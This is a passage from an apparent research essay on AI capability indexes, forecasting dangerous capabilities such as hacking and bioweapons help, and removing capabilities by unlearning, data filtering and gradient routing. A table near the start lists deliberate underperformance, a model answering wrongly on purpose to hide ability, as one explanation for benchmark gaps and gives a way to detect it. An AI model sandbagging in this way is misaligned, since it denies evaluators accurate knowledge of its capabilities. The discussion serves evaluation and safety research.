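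The third benchmark is the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% there corresponds to an ability of 161.6 and a score of 95% to an ability of 176, which implies a slope of about 0.2. A model at 159.7 should therefore score about 41%. This prediction is based on only two benchmarks, and moving the ability by one standard error either way gives a range of 26% to 57%, so a score of 50% would not be surprising.

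Suppose the model scores 5%. The *residual*, the actual score minus the expected one, is −36 percentage points, which is too large to attribute to noise. It could have several causes.

| Possible cause | How it would produce the gap | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised training | The developer trained the model heavily on puzzles and machine learning, but not on mathematics. | The model also does well on new puzzles and machine-learning problems. |
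| Contamination | The training text contained answers to the first two benchmarks. | The model does much worse on new questions of the same kind. |
| Weak elicitation | The tester gave the model poor instructions, too little time to reason or the wrong tools on the mathematics test. | Better instructions, time or tools raise the mathematics score. |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model can solve the problems but gives wrong answers on purpose. | A little training on correct solutions raises the score by more than the model could have learned from them. |

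None of these checks is conclusive. For example, a little extra training can also make up for weak elicitation. A residual can reveal only uneven performance, so a model that held back equally on every benchmark would get a lower index, with no gap for an evaluator to notice.

Very high scores are a weak basis for estimating a model's ability. In *A benchmark is a sensor*, a 50% score on the FrontierMath tier gives a model's ability to within 0.75 points, but a 95% score only to within 4. Epoch AI's new method also can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters it as 99.9%. Taken alone, 99.9% on ARC-AGI implies an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies only 22. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that Epoch AI's index depends on this choice.

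### What works without a mechanism

The FrontierMath prediction relied only on the assumption that the three benchmarks are related in the new model as they were in earlier ones. Other uses of an index need only this kind of assumption too. When tests correlate strongly, an evaluator can run a few and skip the rest. An evaluator can also use an index to compare models from 2023 with models from 2026, although no single test suits both, as long as enough models in between took both the older and the newer tests.

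An index can also stand in for an expensive measurement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Anthropic publishes its own version of the ECI with internal benchmarks added, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (abstatisticalconsulting) uses it to predict the time horizons of two Anthropic models. Such estimates may become more useful, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

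All of this would work for the company with ten specialist systems and a router. Its chemistry score predicts its translation score perfectly. But a high index would be no reason to expect the product to compose good music, because none of the ten systems was trained to. And if the company spent its whole budget on chemistry, the chemistry score would stop predicting the others.

An internal general factor would justify more confidence in both situations, because a new kind of task would probably need the same mechanism, and a new training method that strengthened the mechanism should help with everything. Even then, a model might lack a specific skill the new task required, as the process-overlap account predicts. A change of training method can easily break the pattern, as it did when Huan and colleagues' model got better at mathematics and worse at following instructions. An index made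 up mostly of mathematics tests would have recorded that change as a large gain in general ability.

An evaluator can also rely on an index with a good track record without knowing why it works. If the index has predicted results on each new batch of benchmarks, it will probably predict the next batch too, provided developers keep training models for the same broad range of uses. Relying on it is reasonable for next month's coding test, but much less so for a task unlike anything in the index or a model trained in a new way.

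### Equal scores, different abilities

Two models can have nearly the same overall index and different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared GPT-6 Astra, then at 166 overall, with Claude Fable 5.1, then at 164. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics index was 170, but Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164, so somebody choosing a programming assistant by the overall index would have picked the weaker one. Epoch AI publishes these separate indexes partly for this reason. They express residuals in index points, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall index of 160.

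Models with identical scores on every benchmark can still differ in ability. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, call this *structural confounding*, because a score mixes general ability, skills specific to one benchmark and flaws in the test in unknown proportions. Suppose a test has 50 questions that depend mostly on general ability and 50 that depend mostly on techniques specific to that test. One model correctly answers 40 of the first kind and 20 of the second, and another model correctly answers 20 and 40. Both score 60%. The difference is visible only in their answers to individual questions, and the ECI uses only total scores.

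Hardy and colleagues analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They estimated a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, then reranked the models by the general factor alone. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in that group. At that correlation, about half would have stayed if the rankings differed only by ordinary random error. Many of the models at the very top probably got there through tuning that suited these six benchmarks.

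That is a good argument against choosing a model by its exact place on a public leaderboard, but the same study supports the general factor itself. The factor was strong, and its relationship with model size was far more stable than the raw scores' relationship with size. The leaderboard was also open to anyone, which encourages people to tune models for it. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that it runs some benchmarks itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards, to limit the effect of developers reporting only their best results. It acknowledges that developers can still train for particular benchmarks and get a higher index than they deserve.

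### Do benchmarks measure the right thing?

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. As Kearns points out, people care whether a model can do mathematics well enough to file their taxes, and a benchmark score matters only as evidence of that. Kearns argues that combining many imperfect benchmarks should give a better estimate than using one. Combining them does reduce errors that differ from test to test, but it won't remove a flaw that most benchmarks share, such as using only neat questions with known answers.

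The benchmarks themselves often have problems. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported that of the last eight benchmarks Epoch AI had reviewed, one passed, three were flawed, and four came with too little information to judge. The ADeLe Team, whose project rates questions by the abilities they require, compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with the abilities their questions demand. It scored each benchmark's validity by how closely the two lists matched. Nine of the 14, including one called "Reasoning", scored zero, and the highest score was 40%, for a science benchmark.

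A high average score can also hide unreliability. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each attempt and its errors are random, it has only an 86% chance of being right five times in a row. The ECI is a poor guide to consistency because, as *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) notes, Epoch AI takes a model's best score on each benchmark. This makes sense for estimating what a model is capable of, but somebody who wants to leave a model working unsupervised needs to know how often it fails.

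### How big is a point?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the index linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nothing in the data supports this, and that the size of each step comes from the curve in the formula. With Epoch AI's curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is the same gain in ability as going from 88% to 95%. With a straight line, the first gain would be more than three times the second.

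The two shapes fit the data about equally well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assumed a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index. In their comparison of the two shapes, which Lewis cites, the straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the curve explained 86.4%.

Time horizons show how much the choice of scale can matter. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, this update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, which is absurd. When Epoch AI launched the index, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 points on it. By that rule, the update was worth 6 or 7 points, about a third of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

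Lewis accepts that the choice of curve hardly affects the order of the models or the broad trend. The greater worry is that the benchmarks change along with the models. The index rose faster from 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, but many new benchmarks that test multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. Their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. If the index now measures something closer to reasoning, the change of tests could explain part of the acceleration. Epoch AI found the same acceleration in time horizons and in mathematics benchmarks alone, though not in WeirdML. Lewis thinks the first two could share the distortion, but calls the case far from conclusive.

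An index can be dependable for ranking models but much less so for measuring how fast they are improving. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses an ability scale similar to the ECI to estimate that the price of AI, with quality held constant, falls by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.998), but it shifted the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year.

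### Rating what each question demands

The ADeLe project starts with 18 abilities chosen in advance, including reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge, instead of extracting factors from a table of scores. Experts helped write a scale for each ability, and every question gets a level on all 18 scales. A model's profile shows how its success rate falls as the demand for each ability rises. Researchers compare this profile with a new question's demands to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

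The ADeLe Team tested this on 15 models. It measured the probability that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The average was 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from tasks left out when fitting the predictor. On the left-out tasks, results ranged from 0.73 for the smallest Llama model to 0.85 for GPT-4o. The small drop in the average is encouraging, because an ordinary index is hardest to trust on unfamiliar tasks. However, much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the team first released this work in March 2025, and the scales may not predict their results as well.

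Demand scales also have a fixed meaning. The level of reasoning a question needs doesn't depend on which models are tested, while the ECI's values can shift whenever Epoch AI adds models or benchmarks. But somebody has to choose the 18 abilities and write the scales. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice matters little, as long as researchers then check which scales predict performance.

Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be *jagged*, or surprisingly uneven, although the ADeLe Team also argues that these two descriptions are inconsistent. If a general factor explains 75% of the variance in a test's scores, the remaining variation has a standard deviation half as large as that of the scores, which leaves room for marked strengths and weaknesses.

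We also can't compare the two methods by their published accuracy, because the ECI predicts average scores on whole benchmarks and ADeLe predicts whether a model will answer a given question correctly. Part of ADeLe's advantage may come from judging a question's difficulty from its text, which a method with a single scale could also do. The ADeLe Team says that several dimensions predict substantially better than one.

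Demand profiles could also help in the search for an internal general factor. Researchers could strengthen a candidate mechanism, such as the workspace, and check on how many of the 18 scales the model can then cope with higher demands. It should improve on most of them if the mechanism is general, and on only a few if it is specialised.

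## What a general factor would mean for forecasting dangerous capabilities

Governments and developers want to know in advance when models will be able to break into networks, help somebody make a biological weapon or work unsupervised for days. A direct test can answer that only for a model that already exists. A capability index seems to offer a way to look further ahead, by an argument with four premises:

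1. General ability rises at a predictable rate.
2. Dangerous abilities have risen in step with it.
3. They will continue to do so in future models, including models trained in new ways.
4. High scores on tests of dangerous abilities mean real danger.

If all these premises are true, a forecaster can extend the trend in the index to the level at which an ability becomes dangerous and predict when models will reach it. An internal general factor would mainly strengthen the third premise.

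### How steady is the rise?

According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so anyone who extended their trend would have predicted less than half the actual rise.

The faster trend has also had jumps. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely because of its hacking ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the model brought more than eight months of general progress in two months. The index has been a fair guide while developers trained models the same way, but less reliable when they changed methods.

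### Hazard scores and general scores

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) gave each of 26 chat models a general score, the first principal component of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. The paper compared this score with results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The rank correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. Training compute correlated with the WMDP results about as strongly, at 0.91, 0.83 and 0.86.

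These correlations would have been high in almost any such sample. One model had only half a billion weights, while others had more than a hundred times as many. The general score also included MMLU and a medical exam, which test factual knowledge in a format similar to WMDP's. So the study shows that models that answer more science questions correctly also answer more questions about dangerous science correctly, but carrying out an attack takes more than factual knowledge.

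Tests of what models can do came later, and the best data concern hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a cyber time horizon at an 80% success rate, instead of METR's 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) gives an earlier estimate by a single researcher. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a larger study by the firm Lyptus Research.

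| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* | Cyber | Five years to mid-2025 | 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| METR's data, analysed by AISI | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

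Cyber and software horizons have recently grown at similar rates, and the general index fits them well. At the launch-time rate of 5 index points per doubling, a rise of 14 points a year implies that METR's horizon doubles every 4.3 months. This agreement is the best evidence that hacking ability has kept pace with general ability, although doubling-time estimates for longer periods range from 5 to almost 10 months.

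Capabilities that grow at similar rates can still be at different levels. METR (2026) found that time horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, but that horizons for tasks requiring a model to use a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. A forecaster therefore needs at least a few direct measurements of each hazard before the general trend is useful.

There is less evidence for biology. AISI reports that models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that models beat PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols. Both results show that dangerous knowledge rose while general ability did, but not how closely the two are linked.

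### How well have such forecasts done?

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested whether a general score improves forecasts. Using six ordinary benchmarks, they fitted several methods to older models and predicted the best scores of newer ones. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting the first principal component from the date, and then the benchmark score from that component, reduced the error to 8.2 points. The test periods were short, some only two months long, and none of the benchmarks measured a dangerous capability.

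They then forecast scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks for agents: SWE-bench Verified (software engineering), Cybench (hacking competitions) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where a score of 1 is the human expert baseline). Their general score was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They made one forecast for models in a simple setup and another for models with the best public tools and instructions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results at the end of 2025, along with the median predictions of 421 survey respondents.

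| Benchmark | Forecast, simple setup | Forecast, best setup | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the effect of reasoning models. That omission could explain why models matched human experts on RE-Bench a year earlier than the forecast date of around December 2026. But it can't explain why hacking scored 16 points above the best-setup forecast while software engineering scored 6 points below it. Part of the reason may be that few people had yet tried to get the best out of models on Cybench, the hacking benchmark. Whatever the cause, a forecaster couldn't have used one general number to predict which of the two skills would exceed its forecast.

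The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. One outcome is little evidence against a 30% forecast, but many respondents had argued that models wouldn't give non-experts meaningful help with these weapons, and Epoch AI concludes that they were wrong.

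Forecasts of autonomy have been harder to score. abstatisticalconsulting fitted a line relating Anthropic's internal index to METR's time horizons, with an R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). The line implied that Mythos Preview would complete half of all tasks that take a person 40 hours, and 80% of those that take 5.5 hours. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a similar method on 14 reasoning models, with an R² of 0.977, and predicted a 50% success rate on tasks that take 16 hours. Both lines fit past models closely, but their 50% forecasts for the next model differed by a factor of 2.5.

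METR could say only that the 50% horizon was above 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks. It measured the 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, below the forecast of 5.5 hours. However, METR had tested an early version of the model, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that the forecast was for the stronger version that Anthropic launched. Even if the whole gap were a forecasting error, it would equal only about three and a half months of progress at the recent doubling time for software tasks.

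### Dating a threshold and ranking the newest models

An error of a few months may be tolerable in a forecast of when some model will become dangerous, but it matters much more to a regulator who has to decide which of this month's models is the most dangerous.

Suppose an index correlates at 0.9 with a hazard score across all models. This is a realistic figure, since Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and the individual benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Put both scores on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. Then:

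hazard score = 0.9 × index + scatter

The index accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in the hazard score, which leaves the scatter with a variance of 0.19. The newest models are much more alike in general ability. If their index values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a quarter of the full spread, the index contributes only 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 to the spread of their hazard scores. The scatter is as large as before, so the correlation among the newest models is

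0.225 / √(0.225² + 0.19) = 0.46

If the scores are normally distributed, the model with the higher index also has the higher hazard score in 86% of pairs drawn from all models. Among the newest models, this falls to 65%, compared with 50% by chance.

The same index can still roughly predict when models will reach a dangerous level. Suppose one standard deviation across all models is 15 index points. The scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 0.44, which is equivalent to 0.44 / 0.9 × 15, or about 7 index points. At 14 points a year, that is six months of progress. If each developer's models stay the same distance above or below the line, about two thirds of developers will reach the dangerous level within six months of the predicted date.

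But a government has to be ready for the first dangerous model. Among ten developers with the same index, the one with the highest hazard score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the line, which puts it more than nine months ahead of the forecast. Forecasts based on the average relationship will usually predict too late a date for the first dangerous model.

### Could a new training focus break the trend?

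How far anyone should trust the trend depends on why the scores have correlated.

| Reading | Why hazard scores follow general ability | What a new training focus could do |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Hacking and ordinary tasks depend on the same central ability. | It could add or withhold specific skills, but a large rise in general ability would still bring dangerous abilities with it. |
| Sampling | Hacking uses many of the same small elements as ordinary tasks. | It would raise the hazards that share most elements with the new training tasks, and leave others behind. |
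| Contingent | Developers have improved separate abilities at the same time. | It could break the trend at once, in either direction. |

Mythos Preview is a useful test case because people disagree about where its hacking ability came from. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic didn't train it on security tasks, and that its skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that Anthropic probably used reinforcement learning aimed at these skills.

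Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses an index of cyber benchmarks to estimate that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Mythos Preview's general ability seems to have jumped about as much as its cyber ability, so special training in hacking isn't needed to explain the result.

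But the general jump may partly be a jump in programming. The best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics. A model trained hard on coding would then rise on Anthropic's index and get better at hacking, even if no central ability had improved. This would fit the sampling account and the uneven transfer between subjects in reinforcement-learning experiments.

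If Anthropic's account is right, a dangerous ability improved as a by-product of ordinary commercial training, which counts against a purely contingent reading, at least for hazards close to programming. If the sceptic is right, one developer's choice of training tasks advanced hacking ability by about half a year, and nobody could have predicted that from a general index. Hazards that depend on rarer knowledge, such as laboratory technique, are further from what developers normally train for, so there is less reason to expect them to rise with coding ability.

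The cyber index can't show whether hacking is improving faster than general ability in the long run. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, though sudden jumps remain visible.

### Compute thresholds and company rules

Some laws already use training compute as a stand-in for general ability. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also apply this label on other grounds, including a model's benchmark results. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

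A developer can tell before training whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, which is an advantage, but compute is a cruder predictor than a general score. In Pimpale and colleagues' tests, predicting benchmark scores from compute gave errors about 50% larger than predicting them from the first principal component. A training-compute threshold also doesn't count compute used after training. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose steadily with each multiplication of the compute a model could use during the attack, and AISI saw no plateau. A model can therefore become more dangerous without further training if someone gives it more compute to use.

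Company rules have relied on general ability more directly. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes a policy that required full safety tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo them. There were two ways to qualify:

- a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains
- six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

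Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy required no new tests, although Anthropic ran some voluntarily. Using tests in risk-relevant domains was a sensible precaution, because a new training focus could raise one hazard without much change in an overall index. The six-month limit was also sensible, but six months is a long time for hacking, since the cyber time horizon grows 2.4-fold in that time at AISI's February 2026 rate.

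That trigger belonged to an earlier version of the policy, and Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview cites version 3.0. With that model, Anthropic also began using a general index to look for acceleration, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. The recent slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend. The worry is that AI is speeding up AI research, so a faster rise in general ability is itself the warning sign, with no need to infer a separate hazard.

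Even then, an index is only part of the evidence. Globaia's account of METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic takes its benchmark trend from the company's index. But it notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

### Testing each hazard directly

Direct tests can catch dangers that an index would miss. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index score and still be very capable in its field. An index can also overstate the danger from a product, because it ignores safeguards. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 has filters that pass cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so on those requests it performs about as well as the older model.

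Testing can also show which part of a hazard has grown. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting known software flaws, but found weaker evidence that it was better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on looking for flaws had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

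Dangerous capabilities are hard to forecast when models outgrow the tests. AISI's set of cyber tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had to limit how much text each model could process because success rates were otherwise too high to calculate a time horizon. In harder tests on simulated company networks, a later version of Mythos Preview completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10, but nobody was defending those networks.

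Results from such a test also can't reliably predict real-world risk on their own, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an "evaluation gap". The level of capability that counts as dangerous can change too. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) observes that a hacking skill considered advanced today may become part of routine defence. Some developers haven't set a level at all, so forecasters have no defined threshold to make predictions about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's safety framework 0% for quantified thresholds because it has none for any risk.

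Studies of people using models come closer to measuring danger. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that participants found the harder hacking challenges very difficult even with eight hours and leading chatbots from August 2025. With newer AI agents, people with no cybersecurity expertise can solve all of them. But large studies like this can take months, and by then developers have released new models.

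*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests a compromise. Researchers would use existing human studies to weight several benchmarks by how well each predicts the help a model gives with a particular hazard, then apply those weights to new models' scores. The weights for biology could differ from those for hacking, so the forecast wouldn't rest on one general factor.

This would make better use of benchmark scores than a single index does, but it still assumes that new models resemble those in the human studies. A general index is most useful for deciding when to prepare and roughly how often to test. A developer that adopts a new training method, or starts training on tasks close to a hazard, should run the direct tests again even if the index has barely moved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says current tests aren't yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability, so the developer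 shouldn't treat a negative result as proof that the capability is absent.

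## What a general factor would mean for removing one capability

A developer may want a model that writes software and explains biology but can't break into networks or help someone make a weapon. *Selective removal* means lowering or preventing one capability while leaving the others intact. It should be easy if the dangerous capability depends on parts of the model that no other capability uses, and impossible if it depends entirely on a general mechanism. Attempts at removal are therefore also evidence about why abilities correlate.

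### What the accounts predict

The process-overlap account treats a dangerous skill as a combination of general processes, such as reasoning and keeping track of a goal, and specialized knowledge. A developer can remove the knowledge but not the reasoning, which the model needs for everything else. Suppose a medical question requires both, and a model has a strength of 4 in reasoning. If removal has lowered its medical knowledge to −3, the account's formula gives it a 0.98 × 0.05, or 5%, chance of a correct answer. If the prompt supplies the missing facts, raising its knowledge to 2, the chance becomes 0.98 × 0.88, or 86%, even though the model itself has not changed.

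On the sampling account, the damage from removing one capability depends on how many elements it shares with others. Suppose hacking and ordinary programming each use 50 small elements and share 40 of them. Deleting everything that hacking uses would destroy 80% of what programming uses. Deleting only the 10 elements that programming doesn't use would leave programming intact, but hacking would keep 80% of its elements. By Thomson's rule, the two abilities would correlate at 40/50, or 0.8. When two abilities use the same number of elements, their correlation therefore equals the fraction of one ability's elements that would be lost by fully removing the other.

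A developer can't tell from benchmark scores alone how much removing one capability would damage others. The scores may correlate because the capabilities share parts, or because they share a budget, as in the ten specialist systems. Removal experiments can distinguish between these explanations.

If the mutualism account is right, leaving a subject out of training should also weaken the model in related subjects, but deleting it from a finished model shouldn't. If a single central ability accounted for performance in every subject, neither approach could lower one capability much without lowering the rest.

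### Unlearning in a finished model

*Unlearning* methods change a trained model's weights to remove one kind of knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and an unlearning method called *Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU). RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces useless internal activity, while its activity on ordinary text stays close to what it was. Scores on WMDP fell sharply and general scores changed little, so RMU appeared to separate hazardous knowledge cleanly from general capability.

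Later work suggests that much of the knowledge remained. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from small models in several ways and measured the effort needed to restore their predictions of biology text to normal. Restoring the RMU version took about a seventh of the effort needed for a model never trained on articles about biology or related subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite many similar failures and conclude that models "are not organized in a way that naturally lends itself" to removing capabilities after training.

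The comparison between the two small models supports only the narrower conclusion that RMU hid the biology and left much of it in the weights. The model that had never seen the biology also had general abilities, yet learned the subject slowly, so general ability alone can't rebuild biology quickly and can't explain the RMU version's fast recovery. RMU's failure doesn't show whether a better method could have found and deleted the knowledge. There is some reason to think one could, since switching off selected neurons almost eliminated one model's Python while sparing most of its mathematics.

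### Filtering the training text

A developer can instead keep the model from learning the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) before pretraining. The models scored low on tests of knowledge about biological threats, and their general capabilities were unaffected. Rathi and Radford also cite Chen and colleagues (2025) as showing that document filtering works well against abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

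Filtering lasts better than unlearning. Rathi and Radford put the advantage at about tenfold, both in their own experiments and in *Deep Ignorance*. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes the same two studies as showing an advantage of "orders of magnitude", which is more than the tenfold figure supports.

The difficulty is deciding what to remove. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. Hazardous passages also appear inside harmless documents. GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages, but it learned some basic French from the occasional French quotations in them.

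Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because models small enough for their budget show no measurable ability at truly dangerous tasks, and they used biology to check for damage to a neighbouring subject. They tried two versions:

- **Masking:** the model reads the medical tokens, but the training algorithm doesn't reward it for predicting them.
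- **Removal:** a blank marker also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. When they answered medical questions in their own words, they were correct about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model, while their answers to general requests were not much worse.

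Filtering also worked better in larger models. Rathi and Radford estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the 1.8-billion-weight model trained with token removal, it would need less than 1/7,000 of that model's training compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

The filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as they grew. If medical performance came mainly from a general ability, the gap should have shrunk, because larger models would have more of that ability to make up for the missing text. For medicine at least, a better general mechanism doesn't replace knowledge learned from the text. The measure is biased toward that conclusion, though, because predicting medical articles depends heavily on knowing the vocabulary. A model with 1.8 billion weights is also a weak reasoner, and a leading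 model might work out far more medicine from the biology it still knows.

Token filtering also shows that imprecise methods can make abilities look more entangled than they are. Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters that reduced medical ability equally in models with 521 million weights, and the token filters reduced biology ability less. Part of the loss in biology from document filtering therefore came from discarding harmless text, not from anything medicine and biology share inside the model.

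### Confining a capability to removable parts

*Gradient Routing* (2024) takes another approach. During training, it forces the model to store one kind of knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can delete afterwards. Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version and used it on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. Training then treated each article according to its label:

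1. For articles labelled as biology, the algorithm could change only the reserved parts.
2. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
3. For the remaining articles, the whole network was active and the algorithm could change any of it.

After training, the researchers set the model's reserved parts to zero. At any given level of general performance, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text. Its biology ability was about as hard to restore as that of the model trained with the strictest filter, but learning about other subjects took about 5% more compute.

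The filtered models in this experiment give a small direct measure of overlap. Dropping the biology articles slightly improved predictions of articles on culture, geography and history, because the saved compute was used to train on other text. But it worsened predictions of articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Both the sampling and mutualism accounts predict such losses in related subjects. A simpler explanation is that biology articles contain facts about medicine and the environment, so removing them also removes some of the training text on those subjects.

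Routing still works well when some data is mislabelled. In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the parts of the model reserved for Spanish, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once training had established the reserved parts as the place for Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those parts too, although nothing required it to.

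So developers can train a network to keep a subject separate, with modest drawbacks, but this doesn't show that ordinary training produces the same separation. *Gradient Routing* advises developers to consider whether the division they want fits how networks tend to learn, which implies that some divisions will be harder to impose than others. All the models in these experiments were also tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous.

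### Facts and skills

These experiments removed knowledge of medicine, biology and a language, which all depend on a large stock of facts or words that a classifier can recognise. For such subjects, removal works well and has little effect on general ability, but it has the weakness that the process-overlap account predicts. The model can still read, reason and follow instructions, so it can use facts it never learned if somebody supplies them in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* found this vulnerability in filtered models, and Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have it too.

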